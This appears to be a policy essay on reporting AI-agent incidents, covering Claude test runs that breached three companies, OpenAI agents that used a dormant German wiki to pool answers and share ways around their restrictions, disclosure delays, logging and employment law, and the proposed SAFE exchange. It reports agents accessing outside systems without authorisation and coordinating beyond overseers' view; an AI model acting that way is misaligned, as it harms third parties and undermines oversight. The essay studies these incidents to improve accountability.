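Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review began on 23 July, and that Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the 24th. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months, but people found it within two days of starting to look.

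The review covered 141,006 test runs in which the model could have reached the internet. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved, and that four of the six affected the same organisation. This is the only one of the five cases with a denominator. At that rate, such events are easy to miss. Someone who read 100 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing one. The rate applies only to these tests and assumes the review caught everything.

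Anthropic's account of responsibility is more generous than Amazon's. Its models were working in or with a test environment that another company supplied, yet Anthropic said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" suggest that the supplier was partly responsible. But Anthropic took on the fixes without first settling who was at fault, which is close to Dekker's forward-looking accountability.

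The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have known about those two.

### The dormant wiki

In 2026, AI agents left about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to researchers led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd. The agents pooled answers to their timed tasks and shared ways around their restrictions. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* summarises the research.

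These researchers worked from the wiki's pages and public server logs, without the transcripts that METR had. They attributed nearly 17,000 edits to agents, and about 98.5% of those came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. The technology site tbreak reports that about half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that the researchers saw repeated visits from OpenAI employees after the activity began.

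No single clue is conclusive, because Azure has many customers and anyone can give an account any name. Together, the clues make a good case that the agents were OpenAI's, though Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still describes them as "believed to be" the company's.

The public logs contain much less evidence of what OpenAI knew. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. Their activity dropped to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut them down, but there was a final burst of activity on 1 and 2 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* treats the delay before anyone reported this as a failure of OpenAI's monitoring, but the employees' visits and the sudden stop suggest that somebody there had noticed. Techzine says that OpenAI kept the matter quiet while it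 dealt with Hugging Face. Better monitoring would fix the problem that The Next Web describes, but it would not help if OpenAI already knew.

Critics faulted OpenAI and its silence, not any employee. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that one said the company had refused to answer. By then, volunteers were also finding agents on other sites.

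How a company classifies such an event can decide who hears about it. A security incident goes to people whose job is to contain it, while strange behaviour in a training run may interest only the researchers training the model. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face concedes that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual safety or security categories. The team that saw the message board in May might have had trouble classifying it for this reason.

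Public databases can contain errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated, dates the episode to spring 2024. That date is off by two years, so anyone using it to count incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year.

### How long outsiders waited

Crane told the public about PocketOS himself. In the other four cases, somebody had to find out or decide to speak.

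| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Mid-December 2025 | Before the article, since it had written a postmortem | February 2026, from the Financial Times |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
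| DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July 2026 | Unclear, perhaps June | Early September, from Reuters and outside researchers |

OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the break-in, though its staff had seen the first warning signs eight weeks earlier. Anthropic told the public six days after identifying its incidents, and notified the affected organisations on the third day. Most of its delay came before it identified them, when nobody was searching the logs. A monthly search would have found the April incident by May. Amazon's delay came after it had investigated, so better logs wouldn't have shortened it.

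Protecting engineers from blame would do little about a delay like Amazon's. An engineer who feels safe may tell her employer sooner, but executives and lawyers decide when to tell everyone else. They also face different risks, such as lawsuits and lost customers, whether or not any law requires a report. Steptoe warns that American courts can order companies to hand over the notes their agents write, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to disclose little.

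The published accounts contain almost nothing about what happened to the people involved. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't disclose whether the engineer was reprimanded, lost access to Kiro or went back to work. OpenAI's reports don't mention discipline, possibly because the company punished nobody or because it regards personnel matters as private. A company that had dismissed its on-call responder could have published the same text. To show that it kept its safety records out of disciplinary decisions, a company would have to say so in the report and let someone outside management check.

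## Laws and the SAFE proposal for AI agent records

The AI laws passed so far require some companies to keep logs and report serious harm, but they don't stop a company from disciplining people over what the logs show. Any legal protection Kemp has from her manager comes from older privacy and employment laws, which are much stronger in Europe than in the United States.

### Who has to keep logs and report incidents

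The EU's AI Act applies its logging rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

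For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who checked the match. Investigators have good reason to want those names, but the article doesn't limit how an employer uses them, so the same entry could later support a reprimand.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it presumably applies from the same dates.

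Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

Two American states have similar rules for the firms that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

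| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near misses | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Only as background to an incident report, under the code | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
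| California SB 53 | Providers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York RAISE Act | Providers of frontier models, to a state office | 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

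These laws mostly don't cover near misses. The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. People who study reporting systems often define incidents more broadly. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses.

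California's reporting threshold is higher still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. No harm is required when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This provision works as a narrow near-miss rule. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar attack would probably be reportable in California only if it met the deception criterion.

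None of these rules would require the ticket seller to report the deletion of its bookings, because a coding agent that tidies databases isn't normally a high-risk system and the ticket seller doesn't train models. If the firm operated in the EU, it might still have to report the loss under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. It would have 72 hours from noticing the loss to tell the data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put customers' rights at risk. A general law about personal data may therefore cover more everyday agent accidents than AI laws do.

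The confidentiality rules in the table mainly keep companies' information from competitors and the public. They don't prevent a company from dismissing an engineer whose approval it described to a regulator.

### What an employer may do with the log

In the EU, line 5 of the log is Kemp's personal data, and so is the pseudonymous version as long as her employer can link P-7f3a to her. The GDPR allows a firm to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. If the ticket seller had told its engineers that it kept traces to find faults in its agents, it would struggle to justify using the traces to set Kemp's pay.

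The firm could have named performance management as a purpose from the start, but it would then have needed a lawful basis for the monitoring and had to keep the monitoring proportionate. An employee's consent is seldom enough, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. Kemp can also demand a copy of her own data, which would let her check whether her manager had quoted the trace selectively.

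The European Court of Human Rights considered this kind of monitoring in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer dismissed him in 2007 after reading his Yahoo Messenger messages. In 2017 the court ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They had not properly checked whether the employer had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The ruling allows monitoring, but a vague notice that "we may log your activity" would be a weak defence for the ticket seller.

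In German workplaces with a works council, an elected body that represents staff, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Telemetry that records who approved each command would almost certainly be covered. A works council could therefore insist on a gatekeeper, short retention periods and a ban on using traces in appraisals before the firm turned on the export.

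This right depends on whether the employer can see the data. In January 2024 a works council in Hamburg failed to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the company had no access to what ChatGPT recorded about them. A company that sends every Claude Code session to a central store would have a weaker case.

An agreement with the works council also has limits in court. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a foundry worker accused by his employer of leaving before his shift and claiming pay for it. The court held that the employer could generally use video from an openly displayed camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the recording did not fully comply with data protection law. It also held that an employer and a works council can't bar a court from considering evidence by agreement between themselves. An agreement over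 agent logs would still limit what managers may do from day to day, but it might not keep line 5 out of a dismissal case if the firm alleged that Kemp had acted on purpose.

From December 2027, the AI Act is due to require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, which it classes as high-risk. The Act's logging rules lack this protection. The ticket seller's coding agent would not be high-risk, but a second model that read Kemp's traces and graded her supervision probably would be.

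American law protects Kemp much less. Most private employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and no general federal privacy law prevents them from reading work logs. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring but doesn't restrict what they do with the results.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. The firm could not lawfully fire Kemp and her colleagues for jointly complaining that rushed approvals were dangerous, but she would probably have no such protection if she alone admitted that she had stopped reading approval screens. If staff have a union, the employer usually also has to bargain with it over monitoring that could lead to discipline, as the National Labor Relations Board held in a 1997 case about hidden cameras.

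Technology workers at The New York Times have filed a charge over AI monitoring. A charge is an accusation that the board's staff investigate before deciding whether to pursue it, so it does not establish that the monitoring was illegal. Even a win in a bargaining case might only require an employer to negotiate. That could be enough for a union, since pilots negotiated many of their limits on flight data.

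Whistleblower laws protect some people who report dangers or legal breaches. SB 53 bars frontier-model companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if those employees report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR. It might protect Kemp if she reported the exposed token, because the GDPR requires firms to secure customers' data. But that protection would not excuse her for approving the deletion in four seconds.

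### Why a lawsuit can still reach the log

An employer's promise to its staff does not bind a court. The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows that an American court may demand records even about people who are not involved in the dispute.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed those within 30 days. The order did not affect OpenAI's enterprise customers. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September, though OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had saved.

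OpenAI had offered to search a sample of 20 million de-identified chats and give the newspapers' lawyers only those relevant to the case. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. The courts relied partly on the privacy safeguards: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the chats. De-identification therefore made it easier for the court to order disclosure.

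Those were chats with an assistant, but the same rules of evidence apply to agent traces. Once the ticket seller expected a lawsuit over the lost bookings, it would have to suspend routine deletion of relevant logs. It would also have to postpone its plan to destroy the pseudonym key after a year, since a judge might treat destroying the key as destroying evidence. Nobody in the copyright case needed to know who the users were, but a lawyer for the ticket buyers could argue that Kemp's identity was relevant and that she should testify.

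Companies sometimes try to protect an investigation by having lawyers run it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Kemp's account to the firm's lawyer could be privileged, but emailing the log's seven lines to the lawyer would not make them privileged. The privilege would belong to the firm, which could waive it and use her account against her.

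A separate rule protects documents that a party prepares for litigation. Capital One cited it to withhold a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over because it thought the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. The rule would probably not protect routine safety reviews either, because a firm that reviews every agent incident would struggle to show that it wrote a particular review only because of a lawsuit.

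In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge ruled that a defendant could not claim privilege over documents he had made with Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative. The judge left open whether the documents would have been privileged if a lawyer had directed the work. Until courts settle that, an engineer who asks a chatbot to help her draft an account of an incident may be creating a document that can be used as evidence.

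### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 used legal protection to encourage companies to share sensitive "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the address an attacker used or a rule that blocks it. Companies that share these with the government in the required way don't lose their legal privileges. According to CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, the act also exempts the information from public-records requests, stops regulators from using it for enforcement, and protects companies from liability for sharing it.

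The law firm FMG Law points out that information qualifies only if it meets the statutory definitions. Hidden instructions that hijacked an agent would probably qualify, and the ticket seller's exposed token might count as a security vulnerability. Kemp's habit of approving commands in four seconds almost certainly wouldn't qualify, and neither would most accidents without an attacker. Before companies share a record, the act requires them to remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat, which should remove Kemp's name. But the act's protection covers sharing the record, not the incident, so the ticket buyers could still sue over their seats.

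The act may not last long either. Congress wrote it to expire in September 2025 and has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 23 November 2026). A temporary funding law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. Thirty-five business associations want the final bill to keep that extension (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

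Companies can keep sharing during a lapse, but their lawyers can't tell them with confidence what protection they will have. An agent-reporting scheme that relied on this act would have the same problem every few months.

### What SAFE would require

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for companies to report what their AI agents did wrong and learn from each other's reports. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft on 4 August as a request for comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat developed the draft with other alliance members.

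The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, on 2 September. At that point its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE's deadlines are non-binding proposals.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so. They would also have to report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. That wording would cover the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that reached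 real companies.

The ticket seller's deletion fits these categories badly. Kemp's agent used the firm's token on the firm's database, and nobody outside obtained any data. The firm might report it as a near miss, since the same behavior could have led the agent to a supplier's token. But the main categories concern security breaches, so they may not cover accidents in which an agent damages only its deployer's systems.

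After a reportable event, members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, configurations, versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, approval events and a complete timeline, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). This list covers line 5 and most of the records proposed in the earlier logging schemes. It does not include the operator's own account, so a member could preserve every item and still not know what Kemp thought "bookings" meant.

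TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned article from a company that makes web agents, argues that a list of required evidence also determines which events an institution can see. If the list omits the exact wording of the approval screen, for example, investigators may keep concluding that operators were careless and never find that the screen was bad. The term "configurations" might cover the wording, but the final version of the proposal should state this explicitly.

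Combining the Axios account with one from Cybersecurity Dive, the timetable would be:

- As soon as possible, tell the organisations affected.
- Within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days, send SAFE a confidential first report.
- Within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report.
- Within 90 days, provide an update on the fixes.

The public report is the weakest of these commitments. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer can nearly always find a legal constraint. The four-day report is a firmer commitment, but only SAFE would see it.

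The Linux Foundation describes the analysis as "focused on learning rather than blame", meaning blame between companies or by the exchange. None of the principles in its announcement limits what a member may do to its own staff, although the proposed reviews would cover "human operations". The ticket seller could send SAFE a report with no names in it, receive useful advice about tokens, and still dismiss Kemp.

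### How SAFE differs from aviation reporting

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for SAFE. Both emphasize confidential reports and near misses, but SAFE differs on most of the features that persuade pilots to use NASA's system.

| Feature | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and mechanics | Member organisations |
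| Who receives reports | A public agency that can't punish anyone | An exchange run by the industry alliance, with governments as "non-controlling observers" |
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Members would agree to report |
| Time limit | Ten days, to qualify for a waived penalty | Four business days |
| Identity | NASA removes it and returns the identifying slip | De-identification is a design principle, with no system yet in place |
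| Legal protection | Bar on using reports in enforcement, with a penalty waiver for inadvertent violations | No formal safe harbour |
| Serious events | Accidents and crimes lose the protection | Breaches are the main subject |
| Published lessons | An open database and safety bulletins | Recommendations and, where appropriate, preliminary reports |

The row on serious events shows a problem with fixing SAFE by copying aviation's waiver. SAFE's main category is unauthorised access to other people's computers, which can be a crime. An agent's unintended break-in might not legally count as one, but the company would want to know that before reporting it. A copied waiver would work best for near misses and leave the most important reports unprotected.

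Those near misses may still be the most valuable reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. He also says existing systems for reporting software flaws fit agents poorly, because when a model misuses access it happened to find, there may be no faulty code to patch and no vulnerability to catalogue.

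Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's harness, or scaffolding, is like a flight recorder. The comparison suits agent logs well, but it combines two separate aviation systems, voluntary reporting to NASA and airlines' own monitoring of recorder data. SAFE would collect recorder-style data from companies without the immunity promised to pilots or an agreement between a union and the employer.

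### Whether companies will share anyway

The drafters are relying on security teams' existing habit of exchanging information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Nvidia argues in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* that attackers move too fast for each defender to learn alone. Members have also contributed software to the alliance, including Uber's system for reconstructing agent sessions, which is some evidence that they are willing to share.

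But a SAFE report would often describe the member's own wrongdoing, while sharing news of an attack usually means describing someone else's. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that an opposing lawyer can request the telemetry a company preserves for SAFE.

Suppose a break-in by an AI agent would cost a company $20 million if it became public, and outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out. The company expects to lose $2 million by keeping quiet. If reporting to SAFE raises that chance to 40%, the expected loss becomes $8 million, so reporting must bring $6 million in other benefits to be worthwhile. If the victim already knows, as Hugging Face did, a report adds little risk. SAFE may therefore work best for incidents that somebody has already noticed, and worst for those recorded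 only in company logs that nobody has read.

Some of the companies with the most relevant experience are also missing from the alliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported on the draft, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found in October that they and Meta were still not on the alliance's list. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia told a conference that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval. He also conceded that some members would always ask whether sharing was best for their own business.

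The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an independent body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set practical standards for their public safety commitments. If incident reports were divided between two industry bodies, neither could easily tell that a failure reported once to each had happened twice.

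Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN Development Programme official, accepts the drafters' comparison with aviation but thinks they left out its most important part, an independent body to receive reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls flying into the edge of restricted airspace near a Californian airport after another transmission blocked part of the controller's message. He thought he had been cleared to enter, but the controller had told him to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA because it had neither the power to punish him nor a commercial interest in the result. SAFE has no equivalent body, and Accascina notes that the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

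He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help decide what counts as an incident and to distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to run the exchange or read confidential reports. He wants this settled before the pilot phase because the founders' categories will be hard to change by the end of it. He compares this with the management of internet names, where he thinks private leadership worked well but took almost twenty years to gain international legitimacy.

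He also demands that reports stay confidential and that lessons be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether to publish. This is a sensible test for the final version, because the ticket seller isn't an alliance member and can't benefit from the lesson that agents tend to pick up stray tokens unless someone tells non-members.

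### Reporting without liability

Some proposals would give companies the legal protection that SAFE lacks. Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour for companies that report promptly. AI-4-H (2026), a policy paper, combines mandatory reporting with legal protection. Companies would have to notify the authorities of serious incidents within 72 hours, submit a full report within 30 days and report near misses every quarter. Their reports would be privileged, and regulators would not punish promptly disclosed incidents except for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing.

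In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes legal language that AI companies could adopt to provide this protection. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how companies' terms of service can expose such researchers to bans or lawsuits. The shared name is unfortunate because protecting researchers would help outsiders criticise AI companies, while a safe harbour for the companies could make that harder.

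The main objection is that immunity would let companies hide failures or avoid the consequences. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI providers the deal that pilots get, especially after a series of incidents that became public only when companies chose to disclose them. He adds that controllers can track an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything, while an AI oversight body would depend on what providers volunteered. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least create a common system of record.

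Flores' point about visibility can support arguments both for and against a discount for confessing. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a low chance of detection is a reason to offer a larger discount. But it also makes it hard to check whether a company has confessed to everything. A discount would be safer if inspectors could sample companies' logs at random and the penalty were much higher for an unreported incident than for a reported one.

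In comments on a draft of California's frontier AI report, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability for harm "a risky bet" under uncertainty (LawAI, 2025). Suppose a safer approval screen would cost a provider $3 million but spare it $5 million in expected claims, giving it a reason to build the screen. If reporting an incident cancelled those claims, the provider would save $3 million by not building the screen, and its customers' losses would continue. Waiving a regulator's fine in return for a prompt report does less damage, because victims can still sue.

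A narrower approach would protect the report or the analysis and leave the original records open. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill before Congress described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, partly takes this approach. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency to investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

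Much would depend on how courts read "based on its findings". If the phrase covered logs that a company had given the board, the company could keep its telemetry out of lawsuits by cooperating early. The American rule for accident investigations is better. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. In the ticket seller's case, this rule would let the customers' lawyer use lines 3 to 6 but keep out the board's opinion about why the deletion happened.

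Even this would not protect Kemp from dismissal, which is neither civil nor criminal liability. Her manager could read the board's published findings, recognise the session, and fire her for it.
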